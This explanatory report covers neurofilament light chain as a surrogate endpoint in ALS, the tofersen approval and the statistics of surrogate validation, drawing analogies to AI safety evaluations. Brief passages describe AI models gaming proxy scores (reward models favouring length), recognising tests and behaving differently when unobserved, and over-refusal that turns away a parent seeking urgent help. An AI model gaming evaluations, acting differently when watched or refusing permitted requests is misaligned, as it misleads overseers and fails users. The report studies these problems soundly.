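# Neurofilament as a surrogate endpoint in ALS drug approval, and what it shows about AI safety metrics

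## ALS, neurofilament and surrogate endpoints

Neurofilament light chain (NfL) is a structural protein of nerve fibres. When the fibres break down, it leaks into the spinal fluid and then the blood, where laboratories can measure it. Its level is high in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tofersen, a drug for a rare inherited form of ALS, because it lowered NfL, although the drug's trial had missed its goal for patients' function. The agency used NfL as a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome patients care about because researchers think it predicts that outcome. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on substitute measures when they test whether a system is safe. In both fields, the substitute may be easier to change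 than the outcome it stands for, so it can improve without the outcome improving.

### The disease and its rating scale

ALS most often strikes between the ages of 40 and 70. Patients grow weaker and lose the ability to move, and eventually their breathing muscles fail. Most die within three to five years of their first symptoms, according to the FDA's *Tofersen (Qalsody)*, a case study of the drug's approval. The United States has around 16,000 cases. Between 5 and 10% of them run in families, and about a fifth of those involve a mutation in the SOD1 gene. Tofersen treats this form of the disease.

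Survival varies widely among patients. Benatar, Macklin and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic clinical and biological markers for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis disease progression*, followed 203 patients who met the usual entry criteria for drug trials. Median survival was 30 months from enrolment, counting permanent dependence on a ventilator as death. But a quarter of the patients reached that point by about 17 months, and another quarter had not reached it at 47. A modest slowing of the disease is hard to detect in a trial when patients' own rates of decline differ severalfold.

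Trials mostly track the decline with the revised ALS Functional Rating Scale (ALSFRS-R). Its 12 items cover speech, salivation, swallowing, handwriting, cutting food, dressing, turning in bed, walking, climbing stairs, and breathing, which has three items. Each item is scored from 4 (normal) to 0, so the total ranges from 48 to 0. In *Improving the measurement properties of the Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Functional Rating Scale-Revised*, Young, Chaouch and colleagues (2024) cite a review in which 47 of 51 trials with a functional scale as their main outcome used the ALSFRS-R. Patients in the cohort of 203 lost an average of 0.89 points a month.

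In regulatory terms, the ALSFRS-R measures a clinical outcome, meaning how a patient feels, functions or survives. It is still a rough measure because its total combines scores for different abilities, so a patient who can no longer speak may score the same as one who can no longer use their hands. *Development of a Rasch-Built Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Impairment Multidomain Scale* notes that patients with equal totals may differ in severity and prognosis.

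The points also differ in size. Young and colleagues fitted the answers of 1,120 British patients to a Rasch model, a statistical method that can convert raw scores into a scale with even steps. On the converted scale, the first point a patient loses (from 48 to 47) is worth 6.5 units, as much as the whole drop from 40 to 30. They also calculated that a change of less than about 5 units in one person's converted score could plausibly be measurement error. Recently diagnosed patients lost 0.41 units a month, so a typical patient would take about a year to lose 5 units. Trials can detect smaller differences because a group's average varies much less than a single patient's score.

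The scale also responds poorly over short periods and in advanced disease, and some items improve when doctors manage symptoms better, as the *Italian version of the Rasch-Built Overall Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Disability Scale (ROADS)* notes. A medicine that dries up saliva could raise the salivation score while nerve cells keep dying at the same rate. A blood test that tracks the dying cells more directly is therefore appealing.

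### From nerve fibre to blood sample

Neurofilaments form part of the internal scaffolding of the axon, the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. *Neurofilaments as biomarkers in neurological disorders* (Khalil, Teunissen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they reach the blood. When an axon degenerates, enzymes cut its neurofilaments into soluble, stable fragments. These pass into the fluid between the cells, then into the cerebrospinal fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and then, much diluted, into the bloodstream. The light chain is the easiest of the three main neurofilament chains to detect because it is the most abundant (the healthy ratio of light to medium to heavy is 7:3:2).

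Lu, Macdonald-Wallis and colleagues (2015), in *Neurofilament light chain*, found roughly 74 times as much NfL in the spinal fluid of ALS patients as in their blood serum. But the two levels tracked each other across patients, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect correlation). That is close enough for blood tests to spare most patients repeated lumbar punctures.

Conventional antibody tests cannot detect such small amounts in blood. Single-molecule array (Simoa) made this possible by capturing NfL on microscopic beads, counting each bead as positive or negative, and calculating the concentration from the count. Results are in picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre. Lu's group used another sensitive technique, in which the antibodies give off light under an electric current.

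The level of NfL in blood depends on how fast it leaks from damaged fibres and how fast it is cleared from the blood. Nobody has directly measured the half-life of the fragments. Calculations based on head injuries suggest around 500 hours, or three weeks, though Khalil and colleagues warn that the effective figure varies a good deal between conditions. Blood NfL should therefore lag some weeks behind a change in the rate of damage.

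NfL also rises with age, by about 2.2% a year in healthy adults. It is lower in heavier people, whose larger blood volume dilutes it, and higher in people whose kidneys clear it poorly. Multiple sclerosis, stroke and head injuries raise it too, so it is not specific to ALS. Most of these factors matter more when a doctor interprets one patient's result than in a randomised trial, where chance spreads age, weight and kidney function over both groups. Randomisation would not help, however, if the drug itself changed how the body clears NfL.

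### How well NfL predicts decline

Lu and colleagues studied 167 patients in London and Oxford and 78 healthy controls. Blood NfL was about four times as high in the patients as in the controls. It was higher in patients whose disease had progressed faster, with correlations of 0.47 in London and 0.51 in Oxford. Patients in the top third for NfL had a mortality hazard ratio of 3.91, meaning that at any given time they were dying at nearly four times the rate of patients with low levels. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about two to eight. NfL levels stayed fairly flat over 15 months of follow-up.

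A correlation of about 0.5 is respectable for a single blood test, but it leaves most of the variation between patients unexplained. It was also a correlation with past decline, because the researchers calculated each patient's rate of decline from the first symptom to the first blood sample.

Benatar and colleagues filled that gap with the later cohort of 203 patients, comparing NfL at enrolment with what happened afterwards. Patients in the lowest quarter for NfL lost 0.41 ALSFRS-R points a month and had a median survival of 49 months. Those in the highest quarter lost 1.49 points a month and had a median survival of 17 months. NfL also added to what doctors could predict from clinical measures. After the researchers adjusted for a score built from eight clinical predictors, the highest quarter still had a hazard ratio of 7.3 relative to the lowest.

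The relationship was nonlinear, however. Patients with levels below 40 picograms per millilitre declined by about half a point a month and those above 100 by about one and a half points, with the rate rising steeply in between. Mid-range levels were poor at distinguishing patients by survival. Median survival was 30 months in the second quartile and 26 in the third, with overlapping confidence intervals.

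The wider literature shows an effect in the same direction. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Blood and Cerebrospinal Fluid Biomarkers*, a meta-analysis of studies published from 2019 to early 2025, reports pooled hazard ratios between 2.8 and 4.3 for NfL. It rates most of the studies at moderate to high risk of bias, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

Hardly any of the patients in the two cohorts had SOD1 ALS, the form that tofersen treats. Lu's group excluded anyone with a family history of ALS or a known mutation, and only three of the 203 patients in the later cohort carried a SOD1 mutation. The FDA does cite separate findings that NfL can rise in SOD1 carriers as early as a year before symptoms. But most of the numbers above come from other patients, and applying them to SOD1 disease requires the fairly natural assumption that dying nerve fibres release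 NfL in much the same way whatever the cause.

### Three uses of one marker

All of this evidence concerns prediction in patients who had not been assigned to a new drug. Whether NfL can also be used to judge a drug is a separate question. The usual terms for distinguishing the two come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health.

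A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely people who already have a disease are to have some event or get worse. A single NfL measurement at the start of a trial can serve as one. Researchers can use it to balance the groups, or to recruit patients who are likely to decline fast enough for a drug effect to show. Benatar and colleagues estimated that adding NfL to the standard clinical predictors would reduce the number of patients a trial needs by about a quarter.

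A response biomarker shows that a treatment has had some biological effect, good or bad. Detecting that effect requires repeated measurements and, ideally, a placebo group. NfL works well as a response biomarker because its level changes little on its own. In the cohort of 203 it rose by about 1% a month, so a large fall under treatment stands out. The FDA notes that NfL has also fallen under approved drugs for multiple sclerosis and spinal muscular atrophy. The glossary's narrower term, pharmacodynamic biomarker, refers to a response biomarker that indicates a drug's biological activity without necessarily implying that patients benefit.

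Calling NfL a surrogate endpoint is a larger claim, because it means judging a drug by the change in NfL instead of by the ALSFRS-R or survival. For that to work, the lowering of NfL has to go together with slower decline. It is not enough that patients with low NfL live longer, or that the drug lowers NfL. A cohort study of any size cannot settle this, because nobody in it has had their NfL lowered by the drug. FDA staff found that higher neurofilament levels went with faster progression and worse outcomes, but wrote on a research poster that they were still investigating whether the findings applied in randomised trials.

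Benatar, Wuu and Turner (2023), in *Neurofilament light chain in drug development for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, called the marker "profoundly misunderstood". They accepted NfL as a prognostic marker when doctors measure it early in established disease. They also accepted a fall in NfL as a response marker that could help a company decide whether to continue after a mid-stage trial. They were more careful about NfL as a surrogate endpoint, calling the case for it "nuanced" and dependent on when in the course of the disease patients receive the drug. A more recent review, *The Role of Neurofilaments in Diagnosis and Monitoring of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, is less favorable even about NfL as a response marker and describes the value of neurofilaments for monitoring disease in trials as limited so far.

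### Regular and accelerated approval

US regulators grade surrogate endpoints by how much evidence ties them to the clinical outcome. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that a company can therefore test a new blood pressure drug without waiting for strokes. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data to count as validated.

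A drug's approval route depends on the surrogate's grade. For regular approval, which the FDA calls traditional, a company has to show an effect on a clinical outcome or a validated surrogate. Accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, is for serious conditions with an unmet need. For this route, the company can show an effect on a reasonably likely surrogate or on an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is a clinical measure that doctors can take earlier than the final outcome. For example, the FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, and the company must then find out whether patients live longer.

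For accelerated approval, a company still needs substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug affects the surrogate. The FDA relaxes only the proof that this effect will help patients, and it describes its decision on that point as a judgment about biological plausibility and the available data. The judgment is specific to its context, so a surrogate that the agency accepts for one drug and one group of patients may not be suitable for another.

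A confirmatory trial is supposed to provide the missing proof later. If it verifies the benefit, the drug moves to traditional approval. The FDA may withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it with due diligence. A recent change in the law also lets the agency require the trial to be under way before it grants approval. In the meantime, patients may be taking a drug that has side effects and turns out not to help them, a risk the agency acknowledges.

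### Safety evaluations of AI systems

AI developers use substitute measures for much the same reasons. A safety evaluation is a test meant to show how an AI system would behave, or what harm it could enable, in use. For instance, a developer might give a model a simulated office task in which lying to a supervisor would help, repeat it a thousand times, and count the lies. Developers want to know about harm in use, but it may be too rare to observe before release or may appear only long afterwards, and some harms are too severe to wait for. The FDA gives similar grounds for surrogate endpoints: some clinical outcomes take a very long time to study, and some studies of them would be unethical. An evaluation score is therefore a proxy, a measure used in place of the thing people care about, and people can read it in the same three ways as NfL. It may separate riskier models from safer ones,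 show that a round of training changed something, or take the place of harm in use. The last reading needs evidence that whatever improved the score also reduced the harm. It becomes harder to defend once developers train towards the score, because a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target (Goodhart's law).

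## When a marker can replace an outcome, and when it misleads

Whether a fall in NfL means that the disease has slowed depends on what caused it. Statisticians have studied the conditions under which a marker can replace an outcome since the 1980s, and two hypothetical drugs help explain them. Drug A halves the rate at which nerve fibres break down. Drug B does nothing for the fibres but doubles the speed at which the body clears NfL from the blood.

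### Two drugs with the same effect on NfL

In a simple model, the level of NfL in blood is proportional to its rate of release divided by its rate of clearance. NfL release and functional decline both rise in proportion to nerve damage. The example patient has 80 picograms of NfL per millilitre of blood and loses one ALSFRS-R point a month.

| | Nerve damage (relative) | Clearance (relative) | Blood NfL (pg/ml) | Points lost a month |
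|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | 1 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Drug A | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Drug B | 1 | 2 | 40 | 1.0 |

A patient who starts at 36 points would have 24 a year later without treatment, 30 on drug A and 24 on drug B. A trial that measured only NfL would show the same result for both drugs.

Suppose researchers try to tell the drugs apart with data from untreated patients. Patients with an NfL level of 40 lose half a point a month, those with 80 lose one point, and those with 120 lose one and a half. This relationship is perfect, far tighter than in any real cohort. The researchers would predict that a patient whose NfL falls from 80 to 40 will lose half a point a month, which is right for drug A and wrong by a factor of two for drug B. As with the real cohorts, adding patients would not help, and researchers could not learn what a new drug does from natural differences in how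 fast people clear NfL.

Only treated patients can supply the missing information, most directly through measurements of their function. Early blood samples might also give a hint. If both drugs acted immediately and NfL had its estimated half-life of three weeks, the level three weeks into treatment would be about 60 on drug A and 50 on drug B, because faster clearance also brings NfL to its new level sooner. Real drugs rarely act immediately, though.

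### Prentice's criteria

The American statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. Under his definition, a valid hypothesis test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let S be the surrogate, T the true endpoint, Z the treatment and f a probability distribution. The definition requires that f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T), meaning that the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged.

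Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four conditions for checking this in data:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

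The last condition, often called full capture, matters most because it means a drug cannot change the outcome without changing the surrogate. The distribution of outcomes in each arm of a trial is an average over the surrogate values in that arm: f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS. Under full capture, Z drops out of the first term. If the treatment also does not change the distribution of the surrogate, Z drops out of the second term, and both arms have the same distribution of outcomes.

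Drug A satisfies full capture because patients with an NfL level of 40 lose half a point a month whether or not they take the drug. Drug B violates it because, at the same NfL level, patients on the drug lose a whole point a month while untreated patients lose half a point.

Even with full capture, a treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs give a made-up example with a marker that has three levels and 500 patients in each arm. The risk of a bad outcome at the three levels is 20%, 50% and 80% in both arms, so full capture holds. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle level, half to the best level and half to the worst. This changes the distribution of the marker, but 56% of patients in each arm still have the bad outcome.

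The criteria are also hard to establish in practice. Showing that a surrogate captures a drug's full effect requires proof that the remaining effect is zero. A trial can only fail to detect a remaining effect, and a small trial can easily miss a real one. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with data from 190 patients in a trial of interferon alpha for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. They asked whether losing two lines on a vision chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. Patients with the early loss had 19 times the odds of the later one. After adjustment for the early loss, the drug's effect on the later loss was no longer statistically significant, so the surrogate passed all four tests.

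But passing the test was weak evidence for the surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs also estimated the share of the drug's effect that the early loss explained, a measure that Laurence Freedman and colleagues had proposed in 1992. It is 1 − β′/β, where β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and β′ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The estimate was 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%, so the data were compatible with a surrogate that explained none of the effect.

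Requiring a proven effect on the true endpoint is also awkward because a trial that has shown one no longer needs a surrogate. The criteria apply to one treatment at a time, so validating NfL for drug A would not validate it for drug B. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

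### Individual-level and trial-level association

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail tests with two measures of strength, estimated from many trials together. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and on the true endpoint, βᵢ.

Individual-level association measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint agree within patients, after adjusting for differences between trials and between treatment arms. It is a squared correlation, so it runs from 0 to 1. Trial-level association measures how well αᵢ, the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, predicts βᵢ, its effect on the true endpoint in that trial. In the simplest version it is also a squared correlation, cov(α, β)² / (var α × var β), calculated from one pair of effects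 per trial instead of one pair of measurements per patient. A trial-level value of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate determines its effect on the true endpoint.

A marker can predict how individual patients will fare even when a drug's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. In a trial of drug B, patients with higher NfL would still decline faster than patients with lower NfL, in both arms. That individual-level association could be close to perfect, and the drug's effect on NfL would still be no guide to its effect on function. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar pattern in a set of trials. Patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival.

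The method can support a proposed surrogate or count against it. Buyse and colleagues compared time to progression with survival in four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. To get enough data points, they treated the centres within the two larger trials as separate units. The association was 0.94 at trial level and 0.89 at individual level, and they accepted time to progression as a surrogate. For visual acuity in the macular degeneration trial, the figures were 0.69 and 0.48, which they judged too low.

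A surrogate can show a trial-level association with the outcome without causing it. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish methods that reason through the surrogate's own effect on the outcome from methods that only relate a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the outcome. The difference matters for NfL because the NfL in blood is debris from damaged nerve fibres, and removing it would not save a nerve cell. NfL can still be a good surrogate if the drugs that lower it do so by reducing the damage, and a set of trials can show whether they have.

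Agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for rank the evidence for surrogate endpoints. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted scheme with biological plausibility at the bottom, individual-level association in the middle and trial-level association at the top. The cohort studies of NfL in ALS belong in the middle. This report later discusses the ALS drug trials that bear on the top level.

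### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level figure such as 0.69 is hard to act on because no real surrogate reaches 1 and there is no obvious lower cutoff for "good enough". Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint.

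To find the threshold, an analyst plots each past trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis, then fits a line and draws a 95% prediction band around it. The threshold is the point where the less favourable edge of the band crosses the level of no effect on the outcome. If the trials lie close to the line, the band is narrow and even a small effect on the surrogate is enough to predict a benefit.

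The 2008 analysis by Buyse and colleagues covered ten trials of early colorectal cancer with 10,255 patients. It estimated that a new treatment would have to cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7%, a hazard ratio of 0.93 for disease-free survival, to predict a benefit for overall survival. Because a new trial measures its effect with some error, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.93. For example, a hazard ratio of 0.88 with an interval from 0.80 to 0.97 would be a statistically significant benefit for disease-free survival, but not enough to predict longer overall survival.

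In ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer with 3,089 patients, the surrogate was progression-free survival and the threshold was 0.86. Reductions in the risk of death were about 19% smaller than reductions in the risk of progression. The result depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients in which the treatment did extremely well on both measures. Without that trial, the correlation between the effects on progression-free survival and on survival fell from 0.99 to 0.74, and the threshold fell to 0.77.

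Buyse and colleagues warn that using the threshold means assuming the old relationship will hold for new drugs. Their trials had tested conventional chemotherapy, and the antibodies then entering use worked quite differently. The two invented drugs show how this assumption can fail. If every past ALS trial had tested a drug like A, the trial-level association would be perfect and the threshold would be close to zero. Drug B would easily pass that threshold without helping any patients.

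### How a surrogate fails

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, the best-known account of why surrogates fail, Fleming and DeMets (1996) traced failures to the causal paths that connect disease, treatment, marker and outcome.

In the simplest case, the disease produces both the marker and the outcome, but the marker is not on the path between them. A treatment can then change the marker without affecting the disease, as drug B does. In other cases the marker is on the path, but the disease also does harm by other paths that the treatment does not block, so the benefit is smaller than the marker suggests. For example, a falling count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, predicted death in AIDS patients, but treatment effects on the count explained only part of the effects on clinical outcomes.

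A marker can also miss a real benefit if the treatment works in a way that doesn't affect the marker. A drug that made weakened muscles contract more strongly might help ALS patients climb stairs without changing their NfL levels. Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process, and harmful ones can cancel or outweigh the benefit that the marker indicates.

### The surrogate paradox and the arrhythmia trial

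When such harm outweighs the benefit, the result can be the surrogate paradox, a term Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) introduced in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions in the literature. Drug B is not quite an example, because its patients do no worse than before. It would be one if it also damaged muscle slightly, so that patients lost 1.1 points a month.

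Harmful side effects are only one reason a treatment can improve a marker but worsen the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives two others, drawing on the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is confounding, in which some third factor produces both good marker values and good outcomes. The other is that a treatment may improve the marker in patients for whom the marker matters little and worsen it in the few for whom it matters a great deal, so the average marker value improves while the outcome gets worse.

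The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and patients who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The FDA had approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress these extra beats. The trial tested whether suppressing this marker would prevent sudden deaths. According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

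Journal Watch reported from the final analysis that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators had stopped both drugs early because of the deaths. Patients on the drugs died more often from arrhythmia and from shock after a new heart attack, but non-fatal events were about equally common in the two groups. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) does not establish how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

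The manufacturers' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Sudden death is common in heart patients, so a doctor cannot tell from a single case whether the drug or the disease caused it. The excess deaths became clear only when patients taking the drug were compared with a placebo group.

Statisticians have since worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that together suffice, for a surrogate and an outcome on which higher values are better:

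- Within each arm, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every value s, where 1 stands for treatment and 0 for control.
- At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The arrhythmia drugs must have violated at least one of these conditions, most likely the requirement that treated patients do as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. But nobody could have checked that without counting deaths. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that, in general, researchers can test the conditions only in a study that measured the outcome, and such a study does not need the surrogate. Applying the result to a new study requires assuming that the relation between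 surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same.

They propose a stress test instead, which generates many variations on the relation found in the old study and applies each one to the surrogate values from the new study. The share of variations under which the treatment does harm indicates how fragile the conclusion is. If the treatment does harm only under extreme departures from the old relation, the surrogate result is fairly reliable. The method still depends on a judgement about which departures are plausible, and the arrhythmia specialists of the 1980s would probably have judged a doubling of deaths implausible.

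### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Most of this theory concerns one treatment and one marker. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people search for whatever improves a measure, or train a system to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, following an earlier post by Garrabrant.

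In **regressional** Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. Suppose a company tries twenty drugs in small trials. The average drug lowers NfL by 10%, the best one appears to lower it by 40%, and half of the variation between results is chance. The best estimate of that drug's real effect is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25%. A developer who trains twenty versions of an AI model and releases the one that lied least often in a test should likewise expect it to lie more often in a fresh test. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that choosing the top scorer is still sensible. A second measure with independent errors can correct the estimate.

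That advice assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that relying on an imperfect measure does only mild damage when its errors follow a normal distribution. When very large errors are more common than very large real differences, higher scores among the top scorers can go with worse results on the actual goal. Surrogate theory handles ordinary errors well. Its models account for estimation error, and the rule that a whole confidence interval must clear the threshold guards against lucky results.

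**Extremal failure** occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes, but lowering it too far deprives the brain of blood. Similarly, an AI model that refuses dangerous requests more often is safer up to a point, but one trained to refuse nearly everything will also turn away a parent who asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a battery. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to foresee.

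Surrogate theory covers this only in part. A threshold from past trials is reliable within the range of effects those trials produced, and the colorectal analysis shows how much can depend on a single extreme trial. Stress tests like the one by Hsiao and colleagues let the relationship change, but only by as much as the analyst allows.

A **causal** failure occurs when people change the measure in a way that does not work through the goal. Drug B is the medical example. Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest version metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades. For AI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model that has learned to score answers may reward length. Training against that score then produces longer answers that are no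 better.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for causal failure, which disappears when people select cases with a good score instead of intervening to produce one. Doctors who recruit patients with low NfL will get patients who decline slowly, but lowering NfL with drug B will not slow decline. The same distinction separates a prognostic marker from a surrogate endpoint. Surrogate theory handles this kind of failure best, and full capture and trial-level association are both meant to detect it.

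In the **adversarial** case, someone with a different goal responds to the measure. In medicine this can happen without cheating. Imagine that nine in ten drugs that halve NfL work like drug A and one in ten like drug B. A regulator who approves drugs on NfL alone would be right nine times in ten. Companies learn this and begin to screen compounds for their effect on NfL. If compounds that speed up clearance, like drug B, are easier to find, the mix might shift to half and half. The regulator would then be right only half the time, even though every past trial was accurate.

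With AI, the system being tested may itself respond to the measure. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere. A later section discusses this problem, called evaluation awareness. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the measure, but expected that later ones might.

Surrogate theory covers this form least. The model behind trial-level association treats past and future trials as random draws from one population, but a drug that a company picked because it moves the marker is not a random draw. The nearest thing to a statistical defence is worst-case analysis. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) checks whether a surrogate still points in the right direction across a set of possible situations, whatever causes them. The analyst still has to decide how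 large that set should be, and a company or AI model that would be rewarded for a case outside it may find one. Drug regulators have a cruder safeguard, which is to demand a confirmatory trial.

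## Tofersen: approval on neurofilament after the trial missed on function

The FDA had never based an approval on NfL before tofersen, according to Buracchio (2023), *Introductory Comments*, slides that agency staff presented to outside advisers. Accelerated approval usually lets a drug reach patients before anyone knows whether it helps them, but the trial that showed tofersen's effect on NfL had also measured patients' function for 28 weeks. Function was the primary endpoint, and tofersen missed it. Biogen, which ran the trial, discussed those results with the FDA in September 2021, and the agency approved tofersen in April 2023. The FDA therefore had to decide whether the fall in NfL predicted a benefit that researchers had already looked for and failed to show.

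### SOD1-ALS and how tofersen works

The SOD1 gene encodes an enzyme that converts superoxide, a toxic form of oxygen, into ordinary oxygen and hydrogen peroxide. More than 200 mutations in the gene can cause ALS. Researchers do not fully understand how, but the leading explanation is that the mutant protein misfolds and clumps inside motor neurons and nearby cells. According to the FDA's case study, the clumps disrupt the cells, damage axons and eventually kill the neurons. If so, the disease comes from a harmful protein rather than a shortage of the enzyme, and making less of the protein should help.

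SOD1-ALS accounts for about 2% of ALS cases and affects fewer than 500 people in the United States. Its course depends heavily on the mutation. In its briefing document for the advisers, the FDA (2023) gives a median survival of 1.2 years for A5V, the mutation found in about half of North American families with a known SOD1 variant. With another mutation, G42D, the disease lasts 23.5 years on average.

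Tofersen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that binds to one gene's messenger RNA, the copy of the gene that a cell reads to make a protein. When tofersen binds to the messenger RNA for SOD1, the enzyme RNase H1 destroys that RNA, and the cell makes less SOD1 protein, both normal and mutant. Tofersen binds to a stretch of the RNA that does not code for protein, so the FDA expected it to work the same way for every SOD1 mutation. Doctors inject 100 mg into the spinal fluid by lumbar puncture, giving three doses two weeks apart and then one every four weeks.

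### The design of the VALOR trial

Biogen's VALOR trial enrolled 108 adults with SOD1-ALS at 32 sites in nine countries. Biogen randomly assigned 72 of them to tofersen and 36 to placebo, and neither patients nor staff knew who received which. Treatment lasted 24 weeks, and the final assessment was at week 28. The primary endpoint was the change in ALSFRS-R score. The investigators also measured breathing capacity, muscle strength, SOD1 protein in the spinal fluid and NfL in the blood.

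Biogen limited the primary analysis to the 60 patients it expected to decline fastest, because in a trial this short, patients who barely get worse on placebo cannot show whether a drug slows the disease. Patients with one of nine mutations that usually shorten survival qualified if they had lost at least 0.2 ALSFRS-R points a month before the trial, while patients with any other mutation had to have lost at least 0.9. The other 48 patients received the same treatment, but the statistical plan called only for descriptive analyses of their results and of the results for all 108.

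Deaths complicate this kind of analysis because a patient who has died has no score at week 28. In 2017 the FDA advised Biogen to combine function and survival in one test. The chosen test compares each patient with every other patient, giving +1 for a better outcome, −1 for a worse one and 0 for a tie. It then compares the totals in the two arms.

The plan also set an order for the remaining tests, starting with SOD1 protein and NfL and going on to breathing, strength and survival. Each would count formally only if all the tests before it had succeeded. NfL was therefore a planned secondary measure, but Biogen proposed it as the basis for accelerated approval after seeing the results, at a meeting with the FDA in December 2021. The FDA told the company at the meeting that a single failed trial would make full approval difficult.

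### Effects on function, SOD1 protein and NfL

Among the faster progressors, patients on tofersen lost an average of 7.0 points and patients on placebo lost 8.1. The adjusted difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 5.5. The primary test gave a p-value of 0.97. The FDA's figures for week 28 are below, with tofersen first in each pair.

| | Patients | ALSFRS-R points lost | Difference in points (95% CI) | Change in NfL | NfL relative to placebo |
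|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progressors | 39 / 21 | 7.0 / 8.1 | 1.2 (−3.2 to 5.5) | −60% / +20% | 67% lower |
| Slower progressors | 33 / 15 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 1.4 (−1.1 to 3.9) | −50% / −5% | 48% lower |
| All patients | 72 / 36 | 4.5 / 5.8 | 1.4 (−1.3 to 4.1) | −55% / +12% | 60% lower |

The estimated benefit for the faster progressors was 1.2 points, but the confidence interval was wide. The data are as compatible with a true benefit of 2.4 points as with no benefit, and the drug could also have done some harm.

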